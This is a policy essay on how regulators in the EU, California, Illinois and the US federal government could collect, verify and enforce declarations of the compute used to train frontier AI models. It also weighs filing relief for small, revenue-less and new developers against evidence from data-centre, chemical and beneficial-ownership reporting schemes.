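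The US Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 proposal would have required notifications from owners of very large clusters as well as from developers, so officials could have compared the two sets when a developer rented a cluster. But the owner's first notice would have shown mainly that the cluster existed, so officials would have had to ask who was using it.

Ansari seems to go too far in treating the revoked executive order behind that proposal as a demonstration that reporting by cloud providers is feasible, because the regular collection of reports never began. He does accept that nobody has tested how complete or accurate such reports would be if companies tried to evade them.

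Chip sellers could tell a regulator who is able to train a large model. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, recording each change of owner, and conducting random audits. A regulator could then reasonably ask every company with 20,000 chips for a declaration or a nil return. Owning that many chips doesn't prove that a company trained anything, since it could use them for years just to serve customers. But asking all such companies to file would fix the main gap in the Commerce Department's proposal, under which a company that had never filed owed no nil return.

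Electricity use is a cruder signal. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an openly released language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day. That is less than 7% of what an average site in the EU's data-centre database uses. Frontier training runs use far more power and are easier to detect, but climate simulations can also stand out this way, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would produce a false alarm.

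### Europe's attempt to count its data centres

The EU already collects reports from data centres, but on energy rather than AI. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with more than 500 kW of installed computing equipment must send figures on energy, water, floor space and waste heat to a European database. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024 and the second by 15 May 2025, with further rounds in later years, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts delegated act to assess sustainability of data centres*.

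The 500 kW threshold is low for frontier AI. If each chip draws about 1 kW, a site at the threshold holds roughly 500 chips, and at the speeds in the running example those chips would need 19 months to perform 10^25 operations. So almost any EU site that could train a systemic-risk model should be in the database. Officials can't use it to check a compute declaration directly, because operators don't report how many operations their chips perform. The database is more useful as evidence of what happens when a regulator asks this industry to file reports.

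The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by outside consultants, found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres (35%) had reported by June 2025, nine months after the deadline. The reporting rate was 73% in Germany, 50% in France, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden. Six countries supplied no usable data.

The 35% figure is rough. Only 608 of the reporting sites were confirmed to be above 500 kW, and many of the others had no duty under EU law to report. The estimate of 2,199 sites relies heavily on a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily, and it doesn't show how many sites are large enough to be required to report. Coverage was 28% if all of them are, or 55% if half are. No national government could give the consultants a full count of the data centres in its country.

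The consultants' explanations for the gaps have little to do with deliberate avoidance:

- Germany and the Netherlands sent their national data late, and Ireland had trouble setting up a collection system. These countries have about 35% of the estimated sites.
- Many data centres are landlords that provide space, power and cooling for other companies' machines. They may not have their tenants' figures, or their contracts may forbid them to pass the figures on.
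- Some operators didn't measure everything the form asked for.
- Others filed late or had technical trouble, particularly when uploading data for many sites at once.

The landlord problem was foreseeable. Eight months before the deadline, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) argued that landlords should have to report only what they controlled, and that tenants should have until 2026 to disclose the rest. The association has an interest in lighter duties, but the consultants later described much the same problem.

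In the reports that operators did file, an average of about 90% of the answers were valid across the 15 items the consultants checked. By the measure of completeness used earlier, the database therefore contained about 35% × 90%, or 31% to 32%, of the information it could have. Sites that didn't report account for 65 of the missing percentage points, and gaps in the reports account for only three or four.

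The gaps were also concentrated in certain questions. All the operators gave the year their site opened, and 97% gave valid figures for total energy use, but only 73% did so for the temperature of their waste heat. People more readily answer questions about things they already measure. AI developers could probably supply chip numbers and training days just as easily, but would leave more blanks for discarded synthetic data unless they had recorded it from the start.

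A dispute over confidentiality affected the second round. According to the Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres, the European Commission had promised to keep each site's data confidential and repeated this in February 2025, but the Netherlands had passed a law requiring publication and posted all its 2024 forms. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes the 2025 round as "compromised" by confidentiality concerns. It also credits the Dutch data with exposing persistent quality problems. Publication can evidently make operators less willing to report, but it can also help outsiders find their mistakes.

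In July 2026 the Commission published a revised draft of a mandatory sustainability rating and label for data centres, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. Operators who expect a public rating will have more reason to answer every question, but also to make their answers look good.

### Would third-party reports expose trade secrets?

Cloud customers might reasonably object to providers reporting their compute use to the government, since developers keep that figure from competitors. But the provider already knows the figure, and a developer above the threshold must report its own total to the regulator anyway, so an honest developer would reveal little more. The objection is stronger for customers below the threshold, who would otherwise report nothing. If providers had to report only use above a high level, most of these customers would be left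 out, but it would also be easier to hide a run by splitting it.

Belfield suggests that data centres send auditors anonymised usage reports. In one version, an auditor's system sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Anonymous reports protect customers well, but they can't show who failed to file. They could only show that a data centre had done more computing than its customers declared. The regulator would then need the power to ask for a name. That seems a fair compromise, because officials would learn a customer's identity only after finding a discrepancy.

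A leak or a change in publication rules is a more serious risk, as the Dutch case shows. Operators sent their data under a promise from one authority, and another authority published it. In the EU, compute notifications go directly to the Commission, so 27 national governments don't each hold a copy. A law that extended reporting to cloud providers should keep that arrangement and forbid anyone who receives the reports from publishing them by name.

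For rented space, the simplest approach is to ask each company only for what it knows. The landlord can name its tenant and state how much power it supplied, and the tenant can report its chips. Neither has to get information from the other, and the regulator can compare the two reports.

### Checking the declarations that arrive

The data-centre consultants also tested whether the answers made sense. Some tests compared two answers from the same form, for example to check that the computing equipment didn't use more energy than the whole site. At least 95% of the answers passed each of these tests.

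Operators did worse on tests that combined several answers, which can expose impossible numbers even in a nearly complete form. The consultants divided each site's energy use by its installed power to estimate how many hours a year it would have run at full load. Only 69% of sites produced a reliable result, and some results exceeded 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year. Overall, 77% of sites passed the main range tests.

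An extreme value isn't always a mistake. Some sites with extreme values had been open for only a few months and were cooling nearly empty rooms. The consultants therefore want the database to show a warning when an operator enters an unlikely figure, so that the operator can correct or explain it.

A compute declaration would be easy to test in this way. If the form asked for the number of chips, days of training and peak speed as well as total compute, software could immediately calculate the implied utilisation. It could reject anything above 100% and query anything outside a normal range, such as 20% to 60%. The developer in the earlier example, which took its 95% utilisation figure from a monitoring dashboard, would see a warning before submitting the form. For dense models, the software could also compare the total with the architecture-based estimate.

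These tests wouldn't catch a developer that invented a consistent set of numbers, or one that left its synthetic data out of every field. Requiring an answer in every field can also make the data worse, because a person who doesn't know an answer may type zero to get past it. The consultants found many zeros where the true answer couldn't be zero. This is another reason to let developers mark a figure as not yet known.

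The Danish experiment suggests a way to measure the errors that remain. Because the tax authority picked people at random, the results described all taxpayers and not just those who looked suspicious. An AI regulator has so few filers that it could audit all of them instead. With 16 declarations, four audits a year would cover everyone in four years. The regulator should still choose the order at random, so that a developer that hasn't been audited yet can't rule out being next.

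### Finding a run that no company reports

Outside researchers can find some missing declarations from public information. In an afternoon, the Commission could compare the notifications it has received with a list of models such as Epoch AI's.

Outside estimates are imprecise, as the average gap of 1.4 between the two estimation methods shows, and they are probably worse for developers that publish little. Errors matter more when an estimate is close to the threshold. An estimate of 6.2 × 10^25 could be six times too high and the developer would still have to notify the regulator, but an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 would only have to be 20% too high for no notification to be due. Researchers will also usually miss a model that its developer keeps in-house, because they are unlikely to know it exists.

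With two separate lists, a regulator can estimate how many developers are on neither. Statisticians call this capture–recapture, after its use in counting wild animals. Suppose 16 developers file declarations, cloud companies name 15 developers with large training runs, and 12 are on both lists. The cloud companies named 12 of the 16 filers, or 75%. If they named the same share of all developers above the threshold, there are 20 in total. The two lists together contain 19 different developers, so about one is on neither list.

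This estimate assumes that whether a developer files is unrelated to whether a cloud company reports it. That won't be quite true, since a company that trains secretly on its own chips is likely to be missing from both lists. The real number of developers could therefore be higher, and with so few of them the estimate would be rough anyway. The estimate would still give the regulator some idea of its coverage.

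Employees may be the only source of information about a secret run on a company's own machines. They can also know things that don't appear on any bill, such as when managers approved the plan or how much synthetic data the team threw away. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious safety risks or breaches of the law, but developers there don't have to report their compute use to the state, so failing to report it wouldn't be a breach. An employee can be mistaken or have a grudge, so a regulator should ask questions about a tip before imposing any penalty. In the EU, officials could follow up a tip with a formal request for information.

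### Could the chips keep their own count?

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related ways to monitor, verify or enforce AI rules by how close they are to use. He considers billing records and coarse power monitoring ready now. Identity checks on cloud customers need some engineering and coordination between providers, but no new research. Tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations still need research and development.

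Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for floating-point operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them poorly protected against an owner who wants to change the readings. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, using less than 1% of its area. Another would put a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. If work had started in April 2026, when his paper appeared, the hardware would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

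Even a perfect meter would count the failed experiments and repeated calculations that the Commission excludes, so its total would differ from the figure a developer has to declare. Someone would still have to go through the developer's records to explain the difference.

Ansari finds that the least developed mechanisms are those a treaty between rival states would most need. He argues that even such a treaty should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as with nuclear inspections, because no chip can be fully tamper-proof. A domestic regulator needs less, because it can demand a company's bills, question its staff and fine it for lying. It therefore has little reason to wait for new chips before asking cloud providers for the records they already keep.

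## What should small and new developers have to file?

A developer may count as "small" because it trains only small models (such as a university spin-off with 30 staff), because it has little revenue but trains a very large model (such as a laboratory with $2 billion in the bank and no customers), or because it is new to the rules (such as a supermarket chain training its first model). All three could ask for relief from the filing requirements, but they don't need the same kind.

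On the chips in the running example, at 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 69,000 chip-hours, which comes to roughly $140,000 if a chip rents for $2 an hour. At the same price, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. A start-up can afford the 10^23 run, but only a company with very rich backers or customers can afford the 10^26 run.

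### Companies that use little compute

A company has nothing to notify if its model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the EU can already get the compute figure from the company's technical file for models above about 10^23. I see little reason to demand more. Routine declarations from every company that spends $140,000 on training would mostly describe models that nobody is worried about.

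Small and new developers mainly need an easy way to confirm that they don't have to file anything. For a dense model, a web page that estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens would settle most cases in a minute.

Companies that modify someone else's model may be less sure whether the reporting rules cover them. Suppose a start-up uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a published model that took 3 × 10^26 to train. California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. A commenter on *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the law passed, asked why such a start-up wouldn't have to count both.

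The answer seems to be in the definition of a frontier developer. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The start-up has used only 10^22. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) explicitly covers developers who modify a model only if they themselves meet the definition for the modified version. But it omits the words about what the person has used, so the commenter's question could come up again there. A sentence of official guidance would save many small companies legal fees.

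### Little revenue and a very large model

Under SB 53, frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must report critical safety incidents and publish a seven-item report with each new model. Only developers with more revenue must also produce a safety framework and risk summaries.

Late in the bill's history, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. The figure had risen to $500 million by September 2025, according to the committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which describes the changes as a response to opponents' concerns. Other amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

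The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, which is a poor measure of what a new laboratory can afford. Suppose a laboratory starts in 2026 with $2 billion from investors. In early 2027 it spends about $210 million to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It releases the model in July and earns $600 million by December.

| Date | Revenue in the preceding calendar year | Tier under SB 53 |
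|---|---|---|
| Early 2027, during training | None | Frontier developer |
| July 2027, at release | None | Frontier developer |
| 1 January 2028 | $600 million | Large frontier developer |

The model is on sale for about six months before the laboratory has to produce a safety framework, and if the laboratory never sells anything, it never has to produce one.

A developer below the large tier could file nothing if it keeps its model in-house. The short report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, and only large developers must file summaries of internal use. California would learn about the model only if there were a critical safety incident or an employee came forward.

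The law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A new subsidiary of a large technology company is therefore in the large tier from the start. An investor that provides billions of dollars without gaining control is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count. One of economists' general objections to size thresholds, according to *More on SB 53*, is that large buyers can pass regulated work to smaller, exempt firms. Under this law, a large company could do that by paying an independent laboratory to train a model for it.

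SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, not to those with annual revenue below $500 million (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The attorney general might try to use California's general law against unlawful business practices against smaller developers, but it would be poorly suited to enforcing a filing requirement.

Smaller developers face one kind of lawsuit, because employees responsible for critical safety risks can sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a breach, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

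California can revisit the revenue test, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. For the large tier, the stated aim is a definition that covers "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is a poor measure of resources, since a laboratory can have $2 billion and no sales. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make.

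The department has to weigh criteria similar to those discussed earlier: whether developers can tell in advance if a rule applies to them, whether the measure is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. Last year's revenue does well on the first two but less well on the third, because private companies often don't publish their accounts. Spending on AI over the previous 12 months would be a little harder to measure, but a developer about to spend $140 million on one run knows that in advance.

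The federal FRONTIER Act bill uses a spending test, but its large tier also requires revenue above $50 million, so it would still exclude a laboratory with no sales. A test that developers could meet through either revenue or spending would include it.

### Companies that are new to the rules

A new filer may be a large company. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would immediately be in California's large tier, even though it had never written a safety framework. The post predicts that nearly all such companies will license a model instead, which seems right at these prices. The few that train their own will be able to afford compliance but may need time to prepare.

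Illinois gives developers that newly qualify as large a grace period only for the duty to hire an independent auditor. Under the law Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, a large frontier developer must hire one every year from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming large, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Senate amendment specifies that the later date applies.

The grace period doesn't seem to cover registration. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, which must include much the same details as New York's. The penalty is $1,000 a day, and the Senate amendment gives no extra time to a company that has just become large.

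That creates a problem in January, because a developer could owe penalties before it knows that it is large. Suppose its revenue passes $500 million in the last week of 2028. It becomes large on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty begins on 1 April. But its disclosure statement is due on 1 January, when its accountants may not have finished adding up the year's revenue. If they take until 15 February, the company could owe $45,000, though that is a trivial sum for a company of that size. The FRONTIER Act bill avoids this problem by giving newly large developers 90 days to register.

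A 90-day grace period is reasonable for an audit or a registration form, since either is almost as useful three months later, but it is far too long for a compute notification. The 20,000-chip run lasts 90 days, so a first-time developer whose grace period began at the start of training could finish the model before it had to notify anyone. Officials also know less about first-time developers than about any others.

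### What the EU's maximum fine means for a small company

For a model developer with less than €500 million in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is a fixed €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The last column shows what the maximum would be if it were the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover.

| Annual turnover | Maximum under the present rule | Share of turnover | Maximum if the lower amount applied |
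|---|---|---|---|
| None | €15 million | Not defined | Nothing |
| €20 million | €15 million | 75% | €600,000 |
| €50 million | €15 million | 30% | €1.5 million |
| €150 million | €15 million | 10% | €4.5 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% | €15 million |

The AI Act already uses the lower amount for small companies in other cases. Article 99, which covers fines for breaches such as selling a non-compliant high-risk system, caps fines for small and medium-sized enterprises at the percentage or the fixed sum, whichever is lower. But developers of general-purpose models are fined under Article 101, which has no equivalent cap for small companies.

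The 2026 amendments to the Act probably didn't change this, though a small developer would want to check the final wording of Article 101. The amendments began as a European Commission proposal in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) shows that the proposal defined small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", the next size up, and named both groups in the Act's aim of supporting innovation. Its relief on fines was to extend the Article 99 limit to small mid-caps.

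Article 101 gives small model developers some protection by requiring the Commission to set fines in proportion to the breach. A company with €20 million in turnover is therefore very unlikely to pay €15 million for a late form. But such a company could plausibly have spent only €300,000 training a model that needs a technical file, and the maximum fine for ignoring a request for that file would be 50 times that amount. A cautious lawyer would have to mention the maximum even if they thought it very unlikely.

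The offer of simpler compliance is also vague for model developers. A recital, which explains the Act but creates no duties, calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply with the rules on models. The Act's simplified technical documentation is only for high-risk systems, so a small developer of a general-purpose model must record the same items as Google.

Copying the Article 99 limit into Article 101 would help the company with €20 million in turnover, but it would work badly for a rich laboratory with no sales, whose maximum fine, at three per cent of turnover, would be zero. Such a laboratory can still count as a medium-sized company. The EU's usual definition requires fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A laboratory with 150 staff, no turnover and €2 billion in the bank meets it, unless its links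 to other companies take it over the limits.

### Why small filers don't file

How to treat small companies depends on whether they fail to file because they don't know the rule or because they hope not to be caught. The US Toxics Release Inventory has been useful for studying this. Since the late 1980s, it has required industrial sites that have at least ten employees and handle more than a set quantity of certain chemicals to report each year how much they release or otherwise dispose of.

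*Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting* (Brehm and Hamilton, 1996) studied Minnesota sites that had failed to file required reports. It concluded that ignorance of the rule explained more of the missing reports than deliberate evasion did. The conclusion rests on inference about what managers knew, and it comes from one state in the early years of the scheme. But it fits later research in Belgium, where making a tax letter clearer was enough to bring in more returns.

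This carries over well to a company near the EU's 10^23 FLOP mark, which may have no lawyer and may never have heard of a technical file, but not to one near 10^26. A company that spends $140 million on a single run already knows about AI regulation, but it may not know its own compute total because it left out rejected synthetic data or the attempts made in reinforcement learning. A worked example might fix that, but a reminder that the law exists won't.

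The Toxics Release Inventory also offers a short form, Form A. A site can use Form A for a chemical if, during the year, the site had no more than 500 pounds of that chemical in waste and handled no more than a million pounds of it, with exceptions for some especially persistent chemicals. The site names the chemical and certifies that it was within the limits, but gives no quantities.

The Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that the full form takes about 36 hours per chemical and the short form about 22. The short form doesn't save more time because a site still has to calculate its quantities before it can certify that they are small, and that calculation is a large part of the work.

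People have also long argued over who may use it. In 2006 the agency raised the limit for most chemicals from 500 to 5,000 pounds, provided that no more than 2,000 pounds was released into the environment. Critics objected that communities would lose the figures for many local sites, and Congress restored the old limit in 2009.

Form A is a poor model for compute reporting because it drops the number and keeps the statement that the number is below a limit. A developer that knows which side of a threshold it is on has already worked out its total, so leaving the total off the form saves it a few seconds and deprives the regulator of the most useful item. California's seven-item report has the same fault. A good short form would keep the compute figure and drop nearly everything else.

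### What happened when the US asked millions of small companies to file

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most US companies to tell FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, who really owned or controlled them. The duty fell mainly on small companies. The Act exempted any company with more than 20 full-time US employees, over $5 million in US revenue and a US office, on the theory that large businesses are harder to use as anonymous shells.

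FinCEN expected about 32.6 million existing companies to file. It estimated that filing would cost about $85 for a company with a simple structure and about $2,600 for a complex one, or roughly $22 billion in total in the first year. The law's civil penalty was $500 a day before adjustment for inflation. Many of the companies were one-person businesses whose owners had never dealt with FinCEN.

Reporting began in January 2024. That December, weeks before the deadline for older companies, a federal court in Texas blocked the law nationwide, and further rulings repeatedly changed who had to file and when. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies, so only some foreign companies still had to file. This reduced the expected number of filers from tens of millions to about 12,000.

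Domestic reporting ended partly because of the cost of filing. Opponents also argued that Congress had exceeded its powers, and the administration that ended the reporting was hostile to regulation in general. But opponents also had a large and sympathetic group to defend, the small businesses facing a new form and a daily fine.

Compute reporting has far fewer filers. If 100 developers each spent $5,000 on a declaration, the total would be $500,000, less than 0.4% of the cost of one run at 10^26 operations. The $22 billion is therefore a poor estimate of the burden. The episode is more useful as a warning against setting a threshold so low that thousands of start-ups, universities and hobbyists have to file. They would supply little useful information, and complaints about the paperwork could lead to the repeal of the duties on the largest developers too.

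### Checking that a company is really small

If small companies pay less or file less, some larger ones will claim to be small. The European Chemicals Agency has dealt with this for years. It charges companies to register the chemicals they make or import, and gives small and medium-sized companies large discounts. Companies state their own size when they register, and the agency checks some of them afterwards. A company that wrongly claimed a discount must pay the rest of the fee and usually an administrative charge.

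The agency's checks have found many companies that didn't qualify, often because they counted only their own staff and turnover and left out their parent, subsidiaries or other companies linked to them through ownership. Some of these claims are probably dishonest, but the European rules on linked companies are complicated, and an honest finance director can misapply them.

AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because the US state laws count affiliates' revenue and developers often have complicated ownership. Suppose a developer has revenue of $300 million and a sister company has $250 million. Together they exceed the $500 million threshold, but if the developer looks only at its own accounts, it will file the short report. In most states nobody would notice, since a company below the threshold doesn't have to state its revenue.

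A regulator could ask every frontier developer to state its revenue, list its affiliates and tick the tier it thinks applies. An official could read every answer because there would be perhaps 20 developers to check, whereas the chemicals agency has thousands of companies and has to choose which to check.

A false claim matters more here than it does for fees. The chemicals agency can recover unpaid fees years later with little harm done, but a safety framework is much less useful if it arrives two years after the model went on sale. A developer that knew it was in the large tier should therefore face a larger penalty, and one that misread the rules on affiliates should receive an ordinary correction.

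### Comparing the kinds of relief

A government can make reporting easier by reducing the work involved or by reducing only the risk of punishment. The options differ greatly in how much information the government loses.

| Relief | What the developer saves | What the regulator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | All the work | Every figure from the exempt group |
| Short form | Perhaps 40% of the work, going by the chemical forms | Details of the method; little else if the compute figure stays |
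| Nil return in place of a full filing | Nearly all the work in a quiet year | Almost nothing |
| Longer first deadline | Time pressure, but no work | Early notice, and possibly the whole training period |
| Warning before a penalty | The risk of a fine for an honest oversight | A few weeks on each missing filing |
| Fines scaled to size | The risk of ruin | Nothing, if the fine still outweighs the cost of filing |

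**Full exemption** is the simplest option for everyone, but it loses the most information. If six of the 20 developers in the earlier example had revenue below $500 million and the law exempted them, the regulator would lose 30% of its declarations. It also couldn't tell an exempt developer from one that had failed to file without finding out its revenue. Exemption makes sense for developers below a compute threshold, where the regulator doesn't want the figures, but much less sense for those above it.

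The published estimates for chemical reporting give a rough idea of how much a short form would save. At $150 an hour, the full form's 36 hours of work would cost $5,400 and the short form's 22 hours would cost $3,300. The full form would add nearly 4% to the cost of a $140,000 training run, so the $2,100 saving would be welcome. It would add 0.004% to the cost of a $140 million run. A compute declaration might take more or less time than a chemical one, but it would have to take hundreds of times longer to matter to a company spending $140 million.

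A nil return adds only a small burden for a company that previously filed nothing. It is useful when a developer trains one large model and then spends two years selling it, because officials can see that the developer is still operating.

A longer first deadline suits documents better than figures. Evidence from US annual reports suggests that smaller companies made more mistakes when their deadlines were moved earlier, so a new developer could reasonably have an extra 60 days for its measured total and its description of the method. The first notice needs only a planned total, a start date and an end date. A company that has just booked 20,000 chips can supply those within two weeks, even if it has never filed before.

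A **warning before a penalty** helps developers that don't know they have to file. If Brehm and Hamilton's finding holds for small AI developers, many will file once they are told to, and a fine would add nothing. Some developers might treat the warning as the real deadline, but a regulator can limit this by giving each company only one. A developer that has filed before or already been warned can't plausibly claim that it didn't know.

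Fines should be scaled to a developer's annual revenue or annual spending on AI, whichever is higher. The daily charge suggested earlier, 0.001% of annual revenue, would be zero for a laboratory with no sales, the kind of developer most likely to be missing from the records. Under the broader measure, a laboratory with no sales that spent $400 million a year on AI would pay $4,000 a day. A start-up that spent $2 million and earned less would pay $20 a day, or $600 for a month's delay.

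### Should equal compute mean equal duties?

The argument for giving small developers the same duties as large ones is that a model's capabilities don't depend on its developer's finances. *More on SB 53* says that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". A small developer may even be riskier, since it probably has fewer people working on security and testing. The California legislature partly accepted this argument, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may need more legislation then.

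*More on SB 53*, however, concludes that the law's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size, and it uses the inconsistency to criticise the whole design, not to argue for more regulation. Someone who agreed that revenue is irrelevant to risk could just as consistently exempt every developer.

Equal duties would also remove the jump in obligations at the revenue threshold. A developer that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue must produce a safety framework and regular risk summaries and, in Illinois, undergo an audit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry about the incentives this creates. A developer might delay recording some sales until January, much as companies elsewhere limit their size to stay below a threshold, though it is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid writing a framework.

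The main argument for relief is that compliance costs are largely fixed. Writing a framework, hiring an independent auditor and assessing catastrophic risks may cost a laboratory with 50 staff nearly as much as one with 5,000. Large laboratories already do much of this voluntarily, so the rules cost them little extra and could protect them from new competitors. *More on SB 53* accepts this as a practical reason for the exemption. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also favours a narrow law, but says the law's value depends on California continuing to update its definition of "frontier".

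Bommasani and colleagues, whose report led to SB 53, suggest stating a policy's goal before choosing its threshold. That helps here because the two sides are mostly arguing about different documents. The fixed-cost argument is strong against requiring audits and long frameworks, but weak against requiring a compute figure, which the developer already has.

I would ask every developer above a compute threshold to file the same short declaration by the same deadline, regardless of revenue or age. The heavier duties, audits and frameworks, could start later for new or poorly funded developers, and the size test for those duties should count spending as well as revenue. Penalties should apply both to developers that owe only the declaration and to those with heavier duties, though a developer's first missed filing could bring a warning instead of a fine.

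Under those rules, the laboratory with $2 billion and no customers would declare its planned total within two weeks of booking its chips, and its spending would put it in the large tier. The spin-off with 30 staff would check its total on a web page, find that it was far below the threshold, and file nothing. The supermarket chain would declare its compute by the usual deadline but have a few extra months to find an auditor.
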